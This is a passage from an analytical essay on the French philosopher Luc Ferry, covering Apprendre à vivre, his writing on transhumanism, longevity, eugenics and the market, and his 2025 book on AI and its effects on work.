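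Even by the account of Habib, an opponent, the irregularity lasted only one academic year, because Ferry had an exemption until then. The more damaging report was that he had never taught at Paris 7 since arriving there in the 1990s. In 1998, however, Ferry had told Charles that he was running a seminar on biology. Both accounts can be true if the seminar was separate from the courses he owed the university.

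### *Apprendre à vivre*

Most readers knew Ferry by this time from his popular books. *Apprendre à vivre* ("Learning to live") appeared in 2006 and was translated into English as *A Brief History of Thought*. It is subtitled a treatise on philosophy for the younger generations, and Ferry addresses the reader with the familiar *tu*. The book won the Prix Aujourd'hui, according to UNPI Val de Loire's speaker biography, *Luc Ferry, Philosophe, écrivain*. Ferry had read difficult texts with outsiders at the Collège de philosophie, but in this book he mostly explains the texts for them.

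The book begins with the fear of death. People know that they will die and that they will lose those they love, and Ferry thinks this fear stops them from living well. Religions offer salvation from it through faith in God. Ferry defines philosophy as a doctrine of salvation without God, which seeks the same end by reason alone. A complete philosophy therefore needs a theory of what the world is like, an ethics, and an answer to mortality. Ferry looks for these in five periods, and presents each as a response to what the previous one left unsolved.

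Ferry starts with the Stoics, who saw the universe as a divine and harmonious order. A good life meant finding one's place in that order, and death was only a passage from one state to another. But what survives death in the Stoic universe is no longer a particular person. Christianity promised more, because individuals would rise again and find those they had loved. It also held that people deserve credit for what they do with their talents, not for having them, which Ferry considers the origin of the modern idea of equal dignity. But in his view, Christianity required reason to give way to faith.

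Modern science then destroyed belief in an ordered universe, and the humanists, above all Rousseau and Kant, looked for values in human freedom. Ferry thinks they produced a strong ethics but a weak answer to death, and that people later looked for a better answer in causes larger than themselves, such as the nation or the revolution. Nietzsche attacked those causes as religion in disguise and urged people to love the world as it is. Ferry accepts much of this criticism but rejects the advice, because the world has included Auschwitz. His last chapters describe a present in which competition drives technical progress and nobody knows what the progress is for.

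Ferry's own answer is his secular humanism, and he adds here that people experience truth, justice and love as binding on them. He borrows Kant's idea of enlarged thinking, in which people step outside their own point of view to take in other people's. Thinking this way also prepares them to love someone as an irreplaceable individual. He has little to offer about death itself except the advice to make peace with loved ones while they are still alive. He says he would prefer the Christian promise if he could believe it.

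The method is very good for beginners, who learn what problem a doctrine was meant to solve before they learn the doctrine. But a history organised around salvation has little room for logic or the theory of knowledge, which are a large part of philosophy. Ferry also leaves the Stoics behind partly because Christianity offers more comfort, although a comforting doctrine is no more likely to be true. He applies that standard himself when he rejects Christianity. By his own definition, a philosophy should save people from the fear of death, and it is doubtful that his does.

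### Later books and the *Figaro* column

*La Révolution de l'amour* (2010) develops the part about love, arguing that marriage for love has changed what people hold sacred and would sacrifice themselves for. Ferry's 2008 sequel to *Apprendre à vivre* was about Greek mythology, which became the subject of a comic book series, *La Sagesse des mythes*, from 2016. In *Ne vous mariez jamais ! Vraiment ?* ("Never marry! Really?"), published in April 2026, he asks whether passionate love can survive married life. He concludes that it sometimes can, according to Atlantico's notice of the book (2026). Between these books he also wrote about innovation, transhumanism and AI.

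Ferry has a regular column in *Le Figaro*, a conservative daily, where he writes about politics, schools, ecology and, more recently, AI. He published a volume of columns, *Chroniques du temps présent*, in 2014. According to UNPI Val de Loire, *Le Figaro* and Plon also published his 20-volume series on mythology and philosophy in 2015 and his 30-volume philosophical encyclopedia in 2017. He has also been a commentator on Radio Classique and the news channel LCI. In the civic service report, where he had to cost every option, Ferry had remarked that there was nothing shocking about intellectuals who defend a general idea and leave the practical details to others, since he thought this was, in a way, their job.

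## How Ferry came to write about transhumanism and AI

Ferry came to artificial intelligence through biology. In the late 1990s he ran a seminar on biology and philosophy with Jean-Didier Vincent, a biologist who had written a book on the biology of the passions. He told Charles in 1998 that few philosophical questions interested him more than whether biology was bringing back materialism, the view that mind and body are one physical thing, and that this question would grow in importance. He thought materialism had mostly left French intellectual life along with Marxism and was returning through biologists such as Jean-Pierre Changeux, who looked for the natural foundations of ethics.

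Ferry did not believe that biology could explain human conduct in this way, but he thought the idea deserved a proper discussion because it seemed to have hard science behind it. At that time he saw materialism as a threat to freedom, since people cannot tear themselves away from anything if their genes and neurons determine everything they do. Materialism also implies that if a human being is a very complex living machine, somebody might one day build another one that thinks and feels. Ferry took up that possibility in his later work on transhumanism.

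### *La révolution transhumaniste*

Ferry began with the economic side of the subject. The title of *L'innovation destructrice* (2014) reverses "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new products and firms wipe out old ones. Ferry stresses the destruction. He argues that constant innovation makes societies richer but also ruins trades and traditions, and that nobody has chosen where it leads. He had made a similar complaint in *Apprendre à vivre*.

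Two years later, Ferry (2016) covered both medicine and the economy in *La révolution transhumaniste*. In his summary of the book, he says the subject is not science fiction, because on 18 April 2015 a Chinese team set out to "improve" the genome of 83 human embryos. He asks whether parents might one day choose their children's traits or doctors might halt ageing. He then turns to Uber, Airbnb and the car-sharing company BlaBlaCar. The American essayist Jeremy Rifkin thought such companies marked the end of capitalism and the start of a world of free goods and concern for others, but Ferry expected a harsher and less regulated market. He wanted to rehabilitate the idea of regulation in both medicine and the economy.

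His example is slightly wrong in ways that matter. The Chinese team, Puping Liang and colleagues, reported using 86 embryos, and 18 April was the day their paper appeared online. They chose embryos that could not develop into babies and tried to correct the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. Only a few of the embryos ended up with the intended change. The experiment was a largely unsuccessful attempt at repair, not at "improving" anybody, although the same technique could in principle do both.

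The book's second chapter responds to three well-known opponents of human enhancement. Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the Brazilian edition, says that Ferry gives little weight to Francis Fukuyama but engages seriously with Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas. Sandel worries about an unrestrained will to master what people should accept as a gift, and Habermas thinks that parents who plan a child's genes restrict the child's autonomy. Habermas's argument ought to trouble Ferry most, because it uses Ferry's own idea of freedom against enhancement. Ferry offers four objections to it, which Vilaça finds pertinent. But Ferry also says that the most serious objections to enhancement come from common sense, chiefly that the interventions might be dangerous, and then remarks that a strict precautionary principle would have kept aspirin off the market. Vilaça complains that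 this barely addresses the main question of who has the better reasons.

Vilaça recommends the book as an introduction but finds many simplifications in it. For instance, transhumanists need not be atheists, and they do not suppose that science will answer every human question. The movement is also less American than Ferry suggests, since several of its leading figures have ties to Oxford. The word "transhumanism" may be French. Rey (2019), in *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, cites research that traces it to the engineer Jean Coutrot in the late 1930s.

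Readers disagreed about which side Ferry was on. The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, shared his "fears and reservations" and picked out his example of an electronic chip that treats retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that destroys sight. Ferry asks what would happen if such a chip gave people the eyesight of an eagle. An opinion piece on Israel National News described a "Faustian program" in the same book. Ferry is partly responsible for the confusion, since in his summary he calls some of the prospects exciting and others frightening, and asks above all for people to understand them.

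### Transhumanism without immortality

His later articles are much more favourable. Ferry (2019) contributed an essay on longer lives, *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?*, to an issue of the journal *Pouvoirs* on artificial intelligence. In it he separates transhumanism from posthumanism, which he says depends on the possibility of strong AI, a machine with consciousness and emotions. Ferry (2023) develops the distinction into a six-part definition in *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*.

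The definition starts from medicine. For thousands of years doctors treated the sick and the injured, and Ferry thinks they can now also improve healthy people with stem cells, implants and CRISPR, a tool for cutting and replacing pieces of DNA. He asks why humans should refuse themselves what they already do to a grain of maize. For him, the main aim is a longer youth. He distinguishes this from the rise in life expectancy over the past three centuries, which came largely from preventing early deaths. Some people already lived to 100 in antiquity, and nobody has yet outlived Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. Transhumanists want people to reach 130, 140 or even 150 in good health, and Ferry hopes people would use the extra time to become a little less stupid.

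The next parts are political and moral. Welfare states have reduced social inequality, and Ferry wants medicine to reduce natural inequality by correcting the genetic lottery that gives some children diseases. People would have to stop treating nature as sacred, and here he repeats his earlier argument that nature is not a moral model. He then presents transhumanism as part of the history of democracy. Just as people came to marry for love instead of marrying whomever their parents or village chose, they would come to choose what biology used to impose on them.

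In the sixth part, Ferry excludes immortality, minds copied onto USB sticks, artificial brains and conscious machines from transhumanism. He calls the people who hope for these things posthumanists, and says critics dwell on such fantasies because they make transhumanism easy to ridicule.

He drew this boundary differently in 2016. According to Vilaça, the book already separated a biological transhumanism from a cybernetic posthumanism, but it listed the quest for immortality and a materialist, determinist outlook among the typical features of transhumanism. By 2023 Ferry had assigned both to posthumanism. He had also called transhumanism an ideology with prophets and clerics in 2016, but in 2023 he insisted that genuine scientists had founded it, "not ideologues". He says that new criticisms led him to make the definition more complete, but taking out the parts he did not want to defend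 also made it easier to defend.

Ferry can reasonably defend only part of a movement, but his claim that the posthumanists are a tiny minority whom the media notice because they are frightening is doubtful. Rey points out that Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, presents a posthuman future as humanity's main alternative to extinction. Rey takes the "trans" in the name to refer to humanity as a transitional state. Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineer whom the press often treats as the movement's leader, is not marginal either. Ferry's distinction shows which ideas he accepts, but it does not reliably show what transhumanists believe.

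He is also too confident about the science. His best evidence is the work of Shinya Yamanaka, whose team showed in 2007 that adult human cells can return to a state like that of embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2012. Ferry concludes that scientists can reverse the ageing of cells, and that anyone who calls the fight for longevity science fiction is completely mistaken. The discovery makes the research respectable, but rejuvenating cells in a laboratory is far from keeping a whole person young, and it is weak evidence that anyone will live to 150.

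Ferry treats the case against wanting this with more care. He quotes at length from Cicero's dialogue on old age, which follows the Stoics in taking nature as the best guide. Cicero asks why old age should be less of a burden to someone who lives 800 years than to someone who lives 80, and compares a life to fruit that ripens and falls. Ferry answers with Rousseau, who held that human beings are distinguished by their ability to keep learning and improving, and that old age gradually takes back what they have gained. If education has no natural end, the decline that stops it is an obstacle, and it isn't wise to welcome it. This is a good reason to want more healthy years, though Cicero could reply that it doesn't show how many would be enough.

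### Strong AI

Ferry writes much less about strong AI. He explains that materialists expect it because they hold that humans are already machines, with billions of neurons, and that consciousness once emerged from lifeless matter. A sufficiently complex network of artificial neurons should therefore produce consciousness again. Materialists also hold that thought and the brain are the same thing, and cite as evidence that destroying a person's brain impairs their thinking. Ferry calls this argument both strong and stupid. He then writes that he does not believe "for a second" in this "far-fetched hypothesis" of a conscious machine, and returns to longevity.

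He gives no reason. This is odd, because in 1998 he and Comte-Sponville had agreed that nobody could refute either of their starting points, freedom or necessity. If materialism is a defensible view of human beings, a conscious machine might be one of its consequences. Ferry can reject materialism, but that does not entitle him to call its consequences absurd. A materialist might also doubt that silicon could do what living cells do, so whether a machine could be conscious does not depend on materialism alone.

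Rey argues against the idea of copying a mind onto a computer. He says engineers first described computers as electronic brains, and transhumanists then reversed the metaphor and described the brain as a computer made of meat. He objects that thinking involves the whole body, including the hormones that affect decisions, so a copy of the brain's connections would leave out much of what thinking requires. Ferry would have made a stronger case with this argument than with ridicule. It is less effective against the idea that a machine built from scratch might be conscious in some other way.

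### Eugenics and the market

Religious conservatives and anti-capitalists both attack transhumanism, and Ferry complains that both are quick to make comparisons with Hitler. The piece on Israel National News does this, but along with the invective it raises a serious objection. According to the piece, Ferry cites the fact that 97% of children with Down's syndrome are eliminated before birth and asks who could seriously oppose it. The author thinks this turns the abortion of disabled children into a form of welfare.

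Scientists also make the charge of eugenics. Genethique's *For Jacques Testart transhumanism is a new form of eugenics* reports that Testart, a French biologist, counts Ferry among the "moderate" advocates of transhumanism but thinks moderates and extremists alike promise a perfect health that nobody can deliver.

In his 2023 article, Ferry says that people may call what transhumanists propose "eugenics" if they like, but that it is the opposite of what the Nazis did. He argues that the Nazis imitated nature by eliminating the weak, while transhumanists want to repair what nature has done to the weak, and parents would decide freely. To those who believe in a natural law of divine origin, he replies that the human genome is not sacred, and that doctors should replace a child's faulty gene with a healthy one if they can.

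This argument works well for gene repair, where the child who would have been ill is born healthy, but not for prenatal screening, the case his conservative critic raised. Screening followed by abortion cures no one, because the child with the condition is never born. Ferry could still defend the parents' right to choose, and his emphasis on free choice suggests how he would, but he could not do so by saying that screening helps the weak.

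The objection from the left concerns what enhancement would do to healthy people. Fauvel (2024), in *Le transhumanisme au service de l'idéologie du travail*, argues that today's economy depends on workers who constantly learn and adapt, and that they learn from transhumanism to regard their whole humanity as capital they must invest in. People then hope to transform themselves through technology instead of changing the world through politics. Fauvel thinks people could live longer and also be more alienated. Rey similarly complains that transhumanists propose to improve people one at a time and that for them "the social question does not exist". He adds that companies can profit from the promises even if nobody keeps them, so Google's money does not prove that the project is feasible.

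Ferry had replied to this kind of criticism in advance. He defends a market economy as the only system that produces wealth, but distrusts companies too powerful for any state to control and wants laws to regulate enhancement. He also holds that the transhumanist project does not belong to the companies, because laboratories worldwide would continue research on ageing without them. Above all, he thinks the project gives individuals more freedom.

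Ferry is right that a project can be good even when its sponsors are not. But Fauvel's point is about pressure on individuals. In Ferry's comparison with marriage for love, people can also choose to stay single, whereas a worker whose colleagues have all improved their memory or stamina may lose her job if she refuses to do the same. She would then once again be submitting to something imposed from outside. Regulation might prevent this, but much depends on the rules. Vilaça agrees with Ferry that the market cannot regulate itself here, but observes that neither of them has a proposal.

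### The book on AI

Up to this point AI had been a side issue for Ferry, who treated it mainly as a fantasy that gave longevity research a bad name. It became his main subject in *IA* (Ferry, 2025), a 326-page book published on 15 January 2025. In the subtitle, Ferry asks whether AI will bring a "great replacement" of human beings or complement them. The publisher's summary runs from Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to large language models, which the publisher says now write and make images far better than the most talented people. The publisher also credits Ferry with ten years of research on the subject, which dates his interest back to about the time of *L'innovation destructrice*.

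The book addresses seven questions. Why do these systems perform unexpectedly well? Will there be companies without employees? Can AI be creative in art and literature? Can machines be conscious? Does the technology lead to immortality? How should governments regulate it? How can people overcome their fear by organising a partnership with AI?

According to the summary, most researchers in the field are convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within the next decade and surpass people in every domain. Ferry could accept this forecast and still consider strong AI far-fetched, as he did two years earlier, because he uses that term for a machine that feels, whereas AGI is defined by what a machine can do. In his vocabulary, a system that outperformed everyone at everything but had no inner life would still be weak AI, though the word "weak" has become misleading. The summary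 also does not say that Ferry agrees with the researchers. Consciousness and immortality both return among the seven questions, but this does not mean that he has withdrawn his earlier answer, which was no in both cases.

The statement exaggerated expert opinion when the book appeared. Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Many forecasts have moved closer since then, so the statement, which covers the decade to 2035, looks less exaggerated at the end of 2026 than it did at publication.

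The distinction between ability and consciousness keeps Ferry's philosophy consistent, but it does little to support his hopes of a partnership. If a machine surpassed people in every domain, it is hard to see what people would add to its work. They would still have feelings and the machine might not, but employers usually pay for results. Some customers may prefer a human teacher or nurse, and a law could reserve certain jobs for people. Either would be a society's choice about work, and so a matter for the regulation Ferry has called for since 2016. According to the summary, no politician has yet grasped how much is at stake. That is unfair to the European Union, whose AI Act had been in force since August 2024, although the act deals mainly with people's rights and the safety of AI systems and largely leaves out the future of employment.

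Ferry returned to the subject of employment in his *Figaro* column of 13 May 2026, which set out four scenarios for a world after work. Ground News' *Luc Ferry* (2026) reports its premise, that AI assistants and intelligent robots eliminate 90% of jobs, as Bill Gates has predicted. Gates was less exact in the interviews covered by DailyAI's *Bill Gates* (2025). He expected AI to take over "most things" within ten years, and spoke of excellent medical advice and tutoring becoming free and commonplace. This is not a forecast that nine jobs in ten will vanish, since people may want far more advice and tutoring once they cost nothing, and some will still want them from a person. Ferry's premise is conditional, so he has not committed himself to the 90% figure. Job losses had not come close to that level by the end of 2026.
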